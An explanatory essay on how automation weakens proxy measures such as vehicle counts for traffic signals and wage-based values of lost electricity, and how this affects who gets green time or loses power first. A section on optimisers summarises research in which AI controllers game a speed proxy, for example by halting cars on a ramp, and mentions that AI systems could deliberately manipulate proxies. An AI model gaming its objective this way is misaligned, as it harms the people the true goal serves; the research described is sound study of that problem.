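# Measures That Stand In for People, and How Automation Breaks Them

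## What it means for a measure to stand in for people

A proxy measure is a quantity that an institution records in place of something it cares about but cannot easily observe. Governments, utilities and companies seldom know directly how many people are in a place, what those people need or how well they live. They know how many cars pass a sensor, how much electricity flows through a meter and how many names are on a payroll, and they use these figures to allocate road time, power and money. This worked tolerably well for a long time because driving and working required a person. Machines that drive and work on their own weaken that link, because activity can rise where nobody is present and people can stop producing the activity that institutions measure.

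The *target* of an allocation is whatever the allocation should serve, such as people's need, safety or welfare. The *proxy* is the easily measured quantity used in its place. An *allocation rule* is the procedure people or software use to turn measurements into who gets what and in which order. At a crossroads with an adaptive traffic signal, the target might be the time of everyone travelling, the proxy might be the number of vehicles queuing on each road, and the allocation rule might be a formula that splits the green time between the roads. Social scientists make much the same distinction in different terms. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) separates unobservable theoretical constructs, such as socioeconomic status, from the observable data that a statistical model links to them, and looks for mismatches between the two.

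Institutions have decent reasons for using proxies. Counting people is expensive even where it sounds easy. *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow* (2025) examines lanes open only to vehicles with a minimum number of passengers and treats such a rule as infeasible to enforce on human-driven cars, whereas a sensor in the road counts the cars themselves all day at little cost. Institutions also need measures that are available quickly, since a signal controller has to choose again within seconds. In *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Nguyen (2024) adds that large organisations need collection methods they can repeat everywhere, with standard categories, and that this restricts what they can record at all. Proxies can also protect privacy, since a sensor that counts cars reveals less about anybody than a camera pointed at the seats. The California Public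 Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates self-driving taxis, does ask companies how many passengers they carry, but its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires some of these data in anonymised form, and the public files have gaps where companies have claimed confidentiality.

The choice of proxy is not purely technical, because whoever picks the proxy decides whose need the institution will notice. Nguyen gives the example of a cost-benefit analysis for a new overpass. Planners can document smoother traffic and faster commutes much more easily than the overpass's other effects, so the analysis favors the traffic benefits before anyone has weighed them against the rest. Nguyen also argues, in *Objectivity Laundering*, that metrics hide the fact that there was a choice to make. Traffic engineers made such a choice long before robotaxis, when they had signals count queued vehicles. *OCC-MP*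 (Ahmed, Liu and Gayah, 2024) points out that such a signal may give the right of way to five cars with one person each over a bus carrying fifty.

Counting people would also be a judgement, because it gives a minute of a commuter's time the same weight as a minute of a surgeon's on the way to an operation. Electricity planners face a similar choice when they use the value of lost load, an estimate of what a unit of undelivered electricity costs the customers who wanted it.

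### People and machines in one number

A small model shows what automation does to a measure of this kind. Let A be the activity that an institution measures in some place, H the number of people there, q the activity that each person produces on average, and M the activity that machines produce without any person present or directly served. Then

A = qH + M.

The institution wants to know H but observes only A. So it divides A by the activity per person that held in the past, call it q₀, and obtains

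estimated people = A / q₀ = (q / q₀)H + M / q₀.

When machines do nothing on their own and people behave as before, M is zero, q equals q₀, and the estimate is exactly H. Automation can make the estimate wrong in three ways.

If machine activity M grows, every additional q₀ units add one nonexistent person to the institution's count, and the institution directs resources to *activity without people*.

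Activity per person can fall. If q drops to half of q₀, half of the population vanishes from the estimate, although nobody has left and nobody needs less. Someone whose job a machine takes over still eats and pays rent but no longer appears in a count of payrolls. These are *people without activity*. (If institutions stop depending on what people do, people may also lose influence over them, a worry known as gradual disempowerment.)

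Software can also act on somebody's behalf. Suppose each person's software produces k units of activity, so A = (q + k)H + M. This *delegated activity* does originate with people, and an institution that knew k could divide by q + k. But it usually does not know k, which may vary widely between people. A thousand automated requests may come from one person with a complicated task or from a thousand people making one request each. Discarding all automated requests does not solve the problem, because it also excludes anyone who acts only through software.

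These errors can hide each other. If a thousand people each produce 10 units, the total is 10,000. If each person later produces 6 and machines add 4,000, the total is still 10,000, and an official who watches only the total will not notice either change.

On the other hand, automation does not always upset an allocation. For dividing something up, only relative numbers matter. If every place had machines in the same proportion to its people, each place's share of A would still equal its share of H. The trouble comes when machines cluster. Suppose that q is the same everywhere and that M varies from place to place independently of H. Write s for the standard deviation of qH across places and d for that of M. The correlation between measured activity and the number of people is then

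r = s / √(s² + d²).

The correlation r is 1 when M does not vary. It is about 0.71 when d equals s, and it approaches zero as machines come to account for most of the differences between places. This weakening of the statistical link between a proxy and its target is called *decoupling*. Even a perfect correlation is not quite enough, because a constant M in every place leaves r at 1 but still shifts shares toward the places with few people.

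### Green time for empty cars

Adaptive traffic signals are a clear example because their allocation rule is an explicit formula. One popular family, max-pressure control, comes from radio networks, where it decides which link should send its waiting packets next. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controller at each intersection computes a "pressure" for every phase, meaning a set of movements that get a green light together. The pressure typically depends on the upstream queue minus the downstream queue, so that traffic isn't sent into a street with no room for it. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green. Other versions run through the phases in a fixed order and, as Ahmed and colleagues explain, divide the green time in proportion to pressure. The underlying mathematics treats vehicles as packets,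 and it was not designed to account for how many people each one carries.

Suppose two roads cross at a signal that divides green time in proportion to queued cars, and both roads have free space downstream. Road 1 has 100 cars with an average of 1.5 people each. Road 2 has 120 cars, of which 60 are empty robotaxis and 60 carry an average of 1.5 people each.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100 | 120 |
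| Empty cars | 0 | 60 |
| People | 150 | 90 |
| Share of green time, counting cars | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Share of green time, counting people | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Counting cars gives road 2 twice as much green time per person as road 1. In the model, q is two thirds of a car per person, and on road 2 A = (2/3 × 90) + 60 = 120. A planner who multiplies those 120 cars by the usual 1.5 people per car infers 180 people, double the real number.

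The obvious repair is to weight cars by their occupants, as Ahmed and colleagues propose. Their rule multiplies the difference between the upstream and downstream queues by the average number of people per waiting vehicle. In their illustration, a queue of three vehicles that includes a bus with 20 people outranks a queue of five solo drivers by 8 to 3, where the ordinary rule would have favoured the solo drivers by 3 to 1. But the method assumes that every vehicle holds at least one person, and it substitutes an average where the occupancy of private cars is unknown. With an average of 1.5 for every car, road 2 scores 180 against 150, which is again a 54.5% share, so the correction has no effect in the case that calls for it. The more recent *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) also leaves out empty cars, because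 it tests its signals in a simulation that gives every private vehicle between one and five occupants.

Signals still have reason to count empty cars, because an empty car takes up as much road as a full one. If road 2 gets too little green, its queue may block the junction behind. The number of vehicles remains a good measure of road space, though it has become a worse measure of people. For this reason Ahmed and colleagues continue to count vehicles, not passengers, on the downstream side of their formula, which deals with how much room is left. Even so, under their rule a queue made up entirely of empty cars would have a weight of zero and could be held for as long as anyone was waiting on the other road.

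California publishes enough data to show how often robotaxis are empty. The CPUC has companies report separately the miles a car drives with no passengers aboard or waiting for it (Period 1), the miles from accepting a trip to the pickup (Period 2), and the miles with passengers aboard (Period 3). Period 1 is close to activity without people, while Period 2 is better described as delegated activity because an identifiable person has ordered the car. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) added up the reports of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from August 2023 to December 2025 and found that a passenger was aboard for 53.6% of some 86 million miles. Trips averaged about 1.4 passengers, close to the 1.5 in the example.

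The empty share has since risen. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's Californian miles had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 41.1% in the second. Monthly figures that the website Platform Aeronaut compiles from the regulator's files also give 41.1% for the second quarter. Between the two quarters, total mileage rose 18%, or about 5.2 million miles, of which roughly 4.4 million had no rider. The number of rides fell 3%, so anyone using mileage to estimate ridership would have wrongly concluded that it had grown. By Platform Aeronaut's count, Zoox, a much smaller operator, drove 56.7% of its miles without passengers in June 2026, down from 74.9% in January.

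These are shares of robotaxi miles, not of all traffic. Waymo's best month in California averaged about 51,000 rides a day statewide, so a road where empty robotaxis make up half the queue is still an extreme case. Driving without passengers is also not new. Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40% of miles for ordinary ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft. Those cars have a driver, so assuming "at least one person per vehicle" used to be harmless.

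### Failure without cheating

Hubbard offers several explanations for the rise in empty miles: the fleet grew ahead of demand during a slow July and August, cars were getting into position for new territory, and the recovery was uneven after Waymo had paused its freeway service. The data do not show which is right, but none of them involves anyone trying to fool a traffic signal. Parking rules alone can change how far a fleet drives. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) reports on a simulation of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. With the same demand for trips, the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day when the cars could not wait at the kerb, and less when they could.

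Goodhart's law is the best-known account of how measures fail. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes", a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. One of its examples is a teacher who alters test scores. The empty cars are a different case, because nobody has put pressure on the count.

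One of their categories, "change in regime", does come close. In this category, the proxy relates to the goal differently in different regions, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. Automation also moves a measure into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's account, selection on the proxy moves the system into that region, whereas with automation the world has changed while the institution has gone on measuring as before.

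Economic statistics may also be becoming less informative, though no one has manipulated them. Chopra (2026), in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, compared American states and found that GDP, unemployment and income explained only about 5% of the variation in how far AI capabilities overlap with the skills people use at work. Overlap does not necessarily mean lost work, so the result does not show that anyone is worse off. But it suggests that officials with only the usual indicators would have trouble telling where work is likely to change.

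The distinction affects what an institution should do. It can counter gaming by keeping its formula secret, lowering the stakes or punishing cheats, but these steps don't make a count of cars a more accurate count of people when the 60 cars are empty for honest reasons.

### What an optimiser adds

The two failures can still occur together, and AI makes this more likely. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes AI as a general-purpose optimisation layer that scales whatever objectives people build into it. The paper's argument is conceptual, but there is experimental evidence from traffic.

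Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained AI controllers for self-driving cars that join a simulated highway from a ramp. The target was a short average commute, and the proxy was high average speed, which sounds like the same thing. Smaller models learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp. The many cars on the main road then never had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies across four settings. Performance on the real target fell for five of the proxies, in four cases abruptly as the models grew. It did not fall for the rest, so optimising a proxy more strongly risks harming the real target but does not always do so.

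Speed was a reasonable choice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) confirmed in such a simulator that higher speed goes with shorter commutes when cars drive as people normally drive, and that the correlation breaks down once an AI system optimises for speed. Now suppose the cars on the main road are empty and those on the ramp carry people. Stopping the cars on the ramp would still raise average speed, but this time it would delay every person present.

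Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects, and machine activity can contribute to each. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal; *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the model above, that difference is M. If human and machine activity vary equally across places and both follow bell curves, then machines account on average for half of the excess in the places that an allocator singles out as unusually active. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure too hard depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Such optimisation can be merely useless for the goal or actively harmful, and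 harm is more likely when the tail is long. Machine activity plausibly has a long tail, since a single fleet or server hall can produce more activity than a whole district.

*Extremal* Goodhart arises because an optimiser seeks out extreme cases, which may differ from the ordinary ones in which the measure was checked. The longest queue in town used to consist of commuters, but may now consist of robotaxis outside a depot. In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the measure and what it stands for, as when so many windmills are built in one area that they alter the wind. A traffic signal that favours the busier road makes that road faster, so routing software may send more idle cars down it, and the signal then gives the road even more green time because the count is higher.

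The *adversarial* kind needs a second party with goals of its own. A fleet operator could send idle cars to wait in the queue that its paying passengers are about to join. Nothing in the Californian data suggests that any company does this. But it would cost little, whereas hiring 60 drivers to sit at a red light never made sense, so decoupling makes this kind of cheating cheaper. The second party could also be the AI system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not measure this possibility because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

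As a defence, Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the AI system for straying from a "base policy", roughly the ordinary behaviour under which the proxy was a good one. They prove that this ensures some improvement in the real target, and that the penalty can be weaker the better the proxy correlates with that target under ordinary behaviour. The guarantee therefore depends on a correlation that automation can weaken before any system starts optimising the proxy. For example, if half of the cars that ordinarily use a road are empty, a signal controller that stays close to past practice will keep giving them green time.

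## Putting a price on lost electricity

Electricity planners cannot see how badly somebody needs power, so they usually rely on a proxy called the value of lost load, the estimated cost of each unit of electricity not delivered. Governments use it to judge whether a new power line is worth building, and regulators use it to design penalties for network companies whose customers lose supply. In Great Britain, it also helps determine the price that suppliers pay when they have bought too little power for their customers.

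Suppose that one more megawatt of generating capacity costs C a year and that customers value a megawatt-hour at V. The extra capacity pays for itself if it prevents more than C/V hours of shortage a year. With C at €60,000 and V at €10,000, planners should build until about six hours of shortage a year remain.

Nobody trades outages on a market, so economists must estimate V. Real blackouts would be the best evidence, but they are rare in rich countries. (Cyprus provided a case in 2011, when an explosion destroyed 60% of the island's generating capacity.) Most studies therefore use one of two methods. In surveys, researchers ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage or what an outage would cost them. In production-function studies, researchers treat electricity as an input to economic output and leisure, and infer from official statistics how much of each would be lost without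 it.

### Leisure at the going wage

*Study on the Estimation of the Value of Lost Load of Electricity* (2018) is the most thorough European example of the second method. The consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates (CEPA) wrote it for ACER, the agency through which the EU's national energy regulators cooperate. It was the first study to use a single method to value lost electricity for all types of customer in every member state.

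For firms, CEPA starts from gross value added, which is the value of what a sector produces minus the goods and services it buys in:

value per kWh = dependence on electricity × gross value added / electricity consumption.

Dependence is the share of output that would stop without power. CEPA surveyed businesses and used averages of 80.9% for industry and 68.2% for services.

Households have no gross value added of this kind, so CEPA values their leisure instead. It relies on an argument that the economist Gary Becker made in 1965. People who can choose their hours will work until one more hour of pay is worth exactly as much to them as one more hour of free time, so an hour of leisure is worth an hour's wage. This gives

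V = L × w × s × (E + 0.5N) / K,

where L is the hours of leisure per person in a year, w is the average net hourly wage, s is the share of leisure that depends on electricity, E and N are the numbers of people with and without jobs, and K is the electricity that all households use in a year. Leisure here means all time that people do not spend working, sleeping, eating or on personal care, so it includes looking after children. Earlier studies had simply assumed that half of it depends on electricity. CEPA asked, and used 63.1% for northern Europe and 58.3% for the rest.

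The formula leaves out spoiled food and annoyance. It also gives no value to power that someone needs while asleep, for example to run a breathing machine.

Energistyrelsen's *Bilag 6* (2023), an annex to the Danish Energy Agency's estimate, shows the calculation with real numbers. The agency puts leisure at 2,295 hours a year and the hourly wage at 194.1 kroner, which makes one person's leisure worth about 445,460 kroner a year. Multiplying by 4.35 million people gives roughly 1,938 billion kroner. The agency's survey put dependence on electricity at 0.456, so about 884 billion kroner of that leisure needs electricity. Dividing this by the 7,310,881,000 kWh that Danish households used gives 120.86 kroner per kWh, or about €16.

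CEPA's figure for Denmark is close, at €15.73, although the two studies made quite different assumptions about dependence. The Danish annex does not break down its 4.35 million people into those with and without jobs. The agency probably arrived at this number by counting each person without a job as one half. Denmark had about 5.8 million inhabitants at the time, and if half of them worked, this method would give exactly 4.35 million.

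### Half a wage for people without jobs

Growitsch, Malischek and colleagues (2013), in *The Costs of Power Interruptions in Germany*, take the formula's factor of 0.5 from earlier Dutch work. They explain that people without jobs cannot trade an hour of leisure for an hour's pay, so Becker's argument does not apply to them. These people also have more free time, which makes each hour less scarce, so the full wage might overstate its value. But their time is still worth something, and one half is a compromise, not a measured value. CEPA hoped to improve on the figure with its household survey, but kept it because only 38 respondents had no job.

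The group is large because CEPA counts everyone who does not work as non-employed, including pensioners and children. To test how much the factor matters, CEPA also tried 0.25 and 0.75. The Danish value fell from €15.73 to €13.00 with the lower factor and rose to €18.46 with the higher one, a change of 17% either way. In Greece, where fewer people work, the value changed by 25%.

Suppose machines take over many jobs, and the share of the population that works falls from 60% to 30%. The bracket in the formula then falls from 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 per person to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. With everything else fixed, the household value of electricity falls by about 19%. If the average net wage also halves, the value falls by about 59% in total, even though people need as much light and refrigeration as before.

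A more generous factor would help only a little.

| Weight of a person without a job | Fall when employment drops from 60% to 30% | Fall when the net wage also halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 54% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

Even with full weight for everybody, the value would halve, because the formula prices the leisure of people without jobs at a fraction of other people's wages. If nobody worked for pay, there would be no wage to put into the formula.

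Part of the 19% comes from an inconsistency. One reason for the lower weight is that people without jobs have more leisure, but the formula then assigns them the same number of leisure hours as people with jobs. CEPA allows 11 hours a day for sleep and personal care, which leaves 4,745 hours a year. Somebody who works 1,700 hours therefore has 3,045 hours of leisure, while somebody without a job has all 4,745. Counting people's actual leisure hours, still at half the wage, would reduce the effect of the job losses from 19% to about 7%, but it would not address the lower wage.

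The value for firms would not necessarily fall as much. Gross value added includes profits as well as wages, so a company that replaces its staff with software and produces as much as before keeps its value. This could change how households rank against firms. CEPA's results put lost electricity at €15.73 per kWh for Danish households and €11.59 for Danish services. The range that CEPA reports for Denmark implies that about 48% of the population had jobs. If half of those people lost their jobs and the net wage halved, the household value would fall to about €6.60, well below the value for services.

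### What Texans would pay

Surveys do not use the wage formula. A recent one is described in the *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report*, which ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, submitted to the state's regulator in August 2024. The consultancy Brattle designed the survey and analysed responses from 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses.

Brattle described an outage with a given season, starting time and length, and asked households whether they would pay a one-off fee for an imaginary backup service that would prevent it. Depending on the answer, a household might then see a higher or lower fee. Brattle used a statistical model to estimate how much households would pay on average from these yes-or-no choices, rather than asking them to name a value. Businesses estimated their costs directly, including lost revenue, idle staff and spoiled goods. Brattle then reweighted both sets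 of answers to match the region's population and businesses.

| One-hour outage | Households | Small businesses | Medium and large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use in the hour | 1.8 kWh | 1.9 kWh | 326.3 kWh |
| Cost per customer | $7 | $1,268 | $7,413 |
| Value per MWh | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 |
| Share of all electricity used | 30% | 3% | 67% |

Households would pay surprisingly little more to avoid longer outages. The average household would pay $31 to avoid 16 hours without power and about $44 to avoid three days. Brattle warns against using the estimates for outages of a day or more in disaster planning, because few people have been through one and such outages bring different kinds of costs.

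Outages were most expensive in the sector that ERCOT calls infrastructure, which includes refineries and data centres. An outage there cost $50,180 on average, compared with $8,574 in manufacturing and $3,589 in health care and social assistance. ERCOT does not give a separate figure for data centres, whose costs may differ a good deal from those of refineries. The evidence on large customers is also thin, with only 36 responses plus 26 that Brattle added from a utility's parallel survey.

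### Dividing by consumption

A small business in Texas uses hardly more electricity than a home, yet each megawatt-hour it loses is valued about 170 times as highly. It loses $1,268 in an outage that cuts off 1.9 kWh, which works out to $667 per kWh, or roughly $667,000 per MWh. A medium or large business loses almost six times as much money, but it also loses 326 kWh, so its value is $22,721 per MWh.

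Dividing by electricity use can make the value per MWh rise even when the average outage costs less. ERCOT also calculated its values without the very large customers that connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network. Excluding them lowered the average cost of a one-hour outage for medium and large businesses by a third, to $4,946. But it lowered their average use by three-quarters, to 81 kWh, so the value per MWh rose from $22,721 to $60,974.

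It also affects the regional average. ERCOT weights each group by its share of electricity and gets $35,685 per MWh. Small businesses use 3% of the electricity but contribute more than half of that average, while households use 30% and contribute about 3%.

CEPA's figures have the same property. Its median is €17.76 per kWh for construction and €0.31 for basic metals, mainly because builders use much less electricity than smelters for each euro of value they produce. Among households, the figure is €15.73 in Denmark and €5.52 in Sweden. Many Swedes heat their homes with electricity, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The lower figure doesn't mean that they are nearly three times poorer or less dependent on electricity.

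CEPA points out that higher consumption can raise or lower the value per kWh. It may mean that somebody depends more on electricity, which raises the value, but it also means dividing by more kWh, which lowers it. The second effect makes the measure hard to interpret when people become poorer. In the example above, the household value fell by 59% with consumption fixed. If households then cut their consumption by 59% because they could no longer afford the bills, the value per kWh would return to where it started. A planner might conclude that little had changed, even though households were poorer and using less than half as much electricity.

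A data centre that draws 75 megawatts would have to lose about $297,000 in an hour without power to match the $3,964 per MWh for Texan households. A computing business that earns a lot per unit of electricity could well lose more than that, but one that can postpone its jobs might not. The $50,180 average for infrastructure is not comparable, because it is a cost per outage across sites of very different sizes. In CEPA's figures for information and communication companies, a much broader sector, the Swedish value is four times that for Swedish households, while the Dutch value is about a third of that for Dutch households.

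### When incomes fall

The EU has since moved from the wage formula to asking people. In 2020 ACER adopted a common method for all member states. *The value of lost load for electricity in the Netherlands* (van Benthem, Kreulen and colleagues, 2022) describes and applies it. EU law now defines the value of lost load as an estimate of the highest electricity price that customers are willing to pay to avoid an outage, and countries measure that willingness with surveys. Energistyrelsen notes that the production function can serve as a check, though it is not the prescribed method. In Denmark the survey gave 175 kroner per kWh for all customers together, while the production function gave about 101.

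This is an improvement for anyone without a wage. A pensioner with savings, or a family that lives on dividends from automated companies, can say they would pay a lot to keep the power on, and the survey will count their answer in full. But willingness to pay is also limited by how much money people have. Suppose it varies with income raised to the power η. If η is 1, halving everybody's income halves the measured value of electricity. If η is 0.5, the value falls by 29%. The value stays the same only if η is zero, which means rich and poor would pay the same amount.

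ERCOT's results suggest that income affects the value households place on avoiding an outage. Brattle found that this value depended on whether a household's income was above or below the state median, and its review of earlier studies concluded that low willingness to pay may reflect low ability to pay. More worryingly, households in which somebody's health requires power would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but this difference disappeared as outages got longer. Their need for electricity is unlikely to become more like other households' after many hours without it. Limited budgets may explain the change, and some of these people may also expect to go somewhere else if the power stays off. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

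The Dutch results also depend on money, through the electricity bill. Van Benthem and colleagues surveyed 1,011 households and 301 companies about a typical interruption, which they took to be one hour on a winter weekday evening with a day's notice. Households in city centres would pay 3.28% of their annual bill to avoid it, and large companies 14.01%. A city-centre household that used electricity evenly over the year's 8,760 hours would therefore value the lost electricity at 0.0328 × 8,760, or about 287 times its normal price. Households use more than average on a winter evening, so the true multiple is lower. Annual consumption cancels out of this calculation but the price remains, so, as van Benthem and colleagues observe, the value of lost load rises and falls with the price of electricity if people keep offering the same percentage of their bill.

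Surveys could instead ask how much compensation people would accept for an outage. The answers are almost always higher, and they aren't limited by people's budgets. But according to CEPA, the compensation people ask for generally rises with income too. Surveys therefore don't directly penalize people for having no job, but they still penalize people who have less money.

### Planning and rationing

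The defence of these figures is that economists made them for planning. Planners need a rough total of what outages cost society, and it is reasonable to base that on lost output and what customers would pay to avoid them. ERCOT recommended its figure of about $35,000 per MWh for planning activities. CEPA treats all households in a country as one group, so its number cannot be used to favour a banker's flat over an unemployed neighbour's. CEPA also looked for places that use the value of lost load to set the order in which customers lose power, and found it "not clear" that any formally did.

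The Dutch study used the order of disconnection to calculate the value of lost electricity, rather than using the value to set the order. Van Benthem and colleagues needed a single national figure, so they weighted each group by how much of its electricity the grid operators' existing plans would cut. The result was €68,887 per MWh, though a different order would have changed it little.

Planning can still do harm. In Energistyrelsen's calculation, households account for 37% of the electricity that customers are expected to go without in a future shortage. If the household value fell by 59% and nothing else changed, the national value would fall from about 102 to 75 kroner per kWh. Under the C/V rule, a country that had accepted six hours of shortage a year should now accept about eight. This would affect everyone who loses power in those hours, including people whose need for electricity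 had not changed.

Some researchers want to go further and ration electricity by value. Growitsch and colleagues calculated German values by sector and federal state, partly to inform "optimal load shedding". *Load shedding* means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. They cite a 2009 Dutch study in which de Nooij and colleagues argue that cutting off the regions with the lowest values first is better for welfare than choosing regions at random. This order destroys the least value in euros for a given amount of electricity, but it is better for welfare only if a euro matters equally to everyone. A poor household may sacrifice more by giving up the few euros it would pay to avoid an outage than a rich household does by giving up a much larger sum.

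Growitsch and colleagues use local wages in valuing the electricity households lose, and their estimates range from €9.50 per kWh in one German state to €17.37 in another. Cutting power first where the value is lowest would tend to leave people in low-wage states without electricity before people elsewhere, although high electricity use could also lower a state's figure.

Whether households as a whole would be disconnected first or last depends on the method. In the German figures, a lost kilowatt-hour costs households €11.92 and manufacturers €2.19, so an operator who followed them would cut off factories before homes. The Texan survey gives the opposite order, and an operator who considered only cost would cut off homes first. Saving one megawatt-hour there by disconnecting about 560 homes for an hour would cost $3,964, while disconnecting three medium or large businesses instead would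 cost nearly six times as much.

CEPA suggests that its estimates could inform the order of disconnection "where health and safety requirements allow". Without that condition, an operator who cut the lowest values first would switch off water pumps before banks. In a breakdown by service that it offers with less confidence than its main results, CEPA values lost electricity in Estonia at €1.00 per kWh for water supply, €3.61 for health care, and €33.65 for finance and insurance.

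## Deciding who loses power first

When supply runs short, grid operators work through a series of emergency measures rather than ranking customers by need or by the cost of an outage. If those measures fail, local utilities switch off whole circuits. Who loses power then depends largely on who happens to share a circuit with a hospital or another customer on a critical list. Data centres complicate this, because a site with hardly anyone inside can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. In 2026 American authorities tried to make such sites give up grid power before households, whereas Britain had already given data centres protected status.

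### From alert to blackout

A grid has to match supply and demand continuously, and a large enough shortfall can bring the whole grid down. Load shedding is the last resort to prevent that. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, defines three levels of Energy Emergency Alert. Roughly, an operator at level 1 has committed all the power plants it can. At level 2 it is calling on customers to reduce demand, and at level 3 it is interrupting, or about to interrupt, *firm load*, meaning customers who never agreed to interruptions. An operator may skip levels, but under the rules quoted in the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), it must use every available resource before it asks for level 3.

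PJM, the largest American operator, serves about 67 million people between Chicago and the mid-Atlantic coast. Leaving out one new step that it hoped to add, PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Alert level | What PJM does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Calls on customers it pays to cut demand |
| 2 | Calls on more paid customers, seeks voluntary cuts and runs generators at their emergency maximum |
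| 2 or 3 | Curtails non-essential use in buildings |
| 3 | Has backup generators run, lowers the voltage and finally has utilities cut off firm customers |

Lowering the voltage makes many appliances draw slightly less power without switching them off. In the final step, a "manual load dump", the operator tells each utility how much power to cut, and the utility chooses which circuits to disconnect. Similarly, in Texas, ERCOT starts the process and each utility follows its own published procedure, according to the electricity supplier Constellation.

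A circuit is a line from a substation that typically feeds hundreds or thousands of homes and businesses. Utilities generally keep power on for circuits with critical customers and rotate the outage among the rest. Suppose a utility must shed a share S of its load and protects a share P. If it rotates evenly, everyone on an unprotected circuit is without power for a fraction

S / (1 − P)

of the time. With 40% of the load protected, a cut of 20% leaves each of these customers without power a third of the time. At 50% they are in the dark for five-sixths of the time, and at 60% there is nothing left to rotate. Every addition to the critical list also has a cost for the people who are not on it. If the utility protects half of its load instead of 40%, the same 20% cut leaves the others without power for 40% of the time.

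The circuit is a crude unit for deciding who loses power, because a utility cannot easily spare one home unless it can control individual meters. A house next to a hospital may keep its power because it shares the hospital's line, while someone a mile away who depends on a breathing machine loses power with the rest of the street.

Machines can also distort how an operator divides a power cut between utilities. Activity without people usually brings a place more resources, but here it can leave residents with larger cuts. Suppose two utilities serve the same number of people, whose homes use 1,000 megawatts in each area, and the second utility also serves a 500-megawatt data centre. The operator needs to shed 250 megawatts and divides the cut in proportion to demand, so the first utility must shed 100 and the second 150. If the second utility cannot switch off the data centre, its homes lose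 15% of their power, while homes in the first area lose 10%.

### Winter Storm Uri

Texas reached the last step in February 2021, when extreme cold during Winter Storm Uri raised demand and disabled power plants. ERCOT ordered utilities to shed 20,000 megawatts, the largest manually controlled load shedding in American history. According to Quartz, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Utilities had meant to rotate the outages, but the cuts were so deep that many utilities had too few unprotected circuits left to rotate between.

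The Texas Comptroller put the death toll at 210 or more, and the state health department's final count was 246. A joint report by federal regulators and NERC, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, describes people dying in their own homes of hypothermia or while trying to keep warm. Load shedding did not cause all of these deaths, since the storm also froze roads and pipes.

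The critical lists made the shortage worse because they omitted many of the facilities that produce, process and move natural gas. Utilities therefore cut power to sites that supplied fuel to gas-fired power plants. To a utility, a gas compressor looked like any other industrial customer, and its meter didn't show that homes elsewhere depended on it. Texas law now has a separate designation for critical natural gas facilities.

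### Backup generators as a last resort

Many data centres have backup generators for when the grid fails. In 2026 the Department of Energy began to let grid operators call on these generators before the grid fails, using section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows the energy secretary to order power generation in an emergency. The first order went to ERCOT on 24 January and ran until 27 January (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). PJM received one for 26 to 31 January, during Winter Storm Fern.

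The Department of Energy issued PJM another order, *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), for 18 to 20 May, when unseasonal heat left PJM expecting less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves at the peak. The department issued a further order in early July, which it extended to 7 July, and one on 1 September that lasted until 8 September (American Public Power Association, 2026).

The orders have nearly the same terms. An operator may direct backup generators at data centres and other large industrial and commercial sites to run as a last resort, just before it declares level 3 or during level 3. In its request for the May order, PJM said it aimed to help avoid cutting off homes. Bloomberg Law's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) similarly described the January order as a way to free up power for households and hospitals.

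PJM forecast a peak of about 162,860 megawatts for 2 July. It later told the department that conditions that evening had nearly forced it to use this authority to call on the generators.

The orders exempt any generator that serves "a critical reliability or backup need". Their examples are defence and homeland security sites, first responders, air traffic control, hospitals, emergency call centres, water and wastewater plants, gas pipelines and gas gathering facilities. They also exempt "other similar facilities", which leaves room for judgement. In its January notice to utilities, PJM treated the exemption as something to decide case by case.

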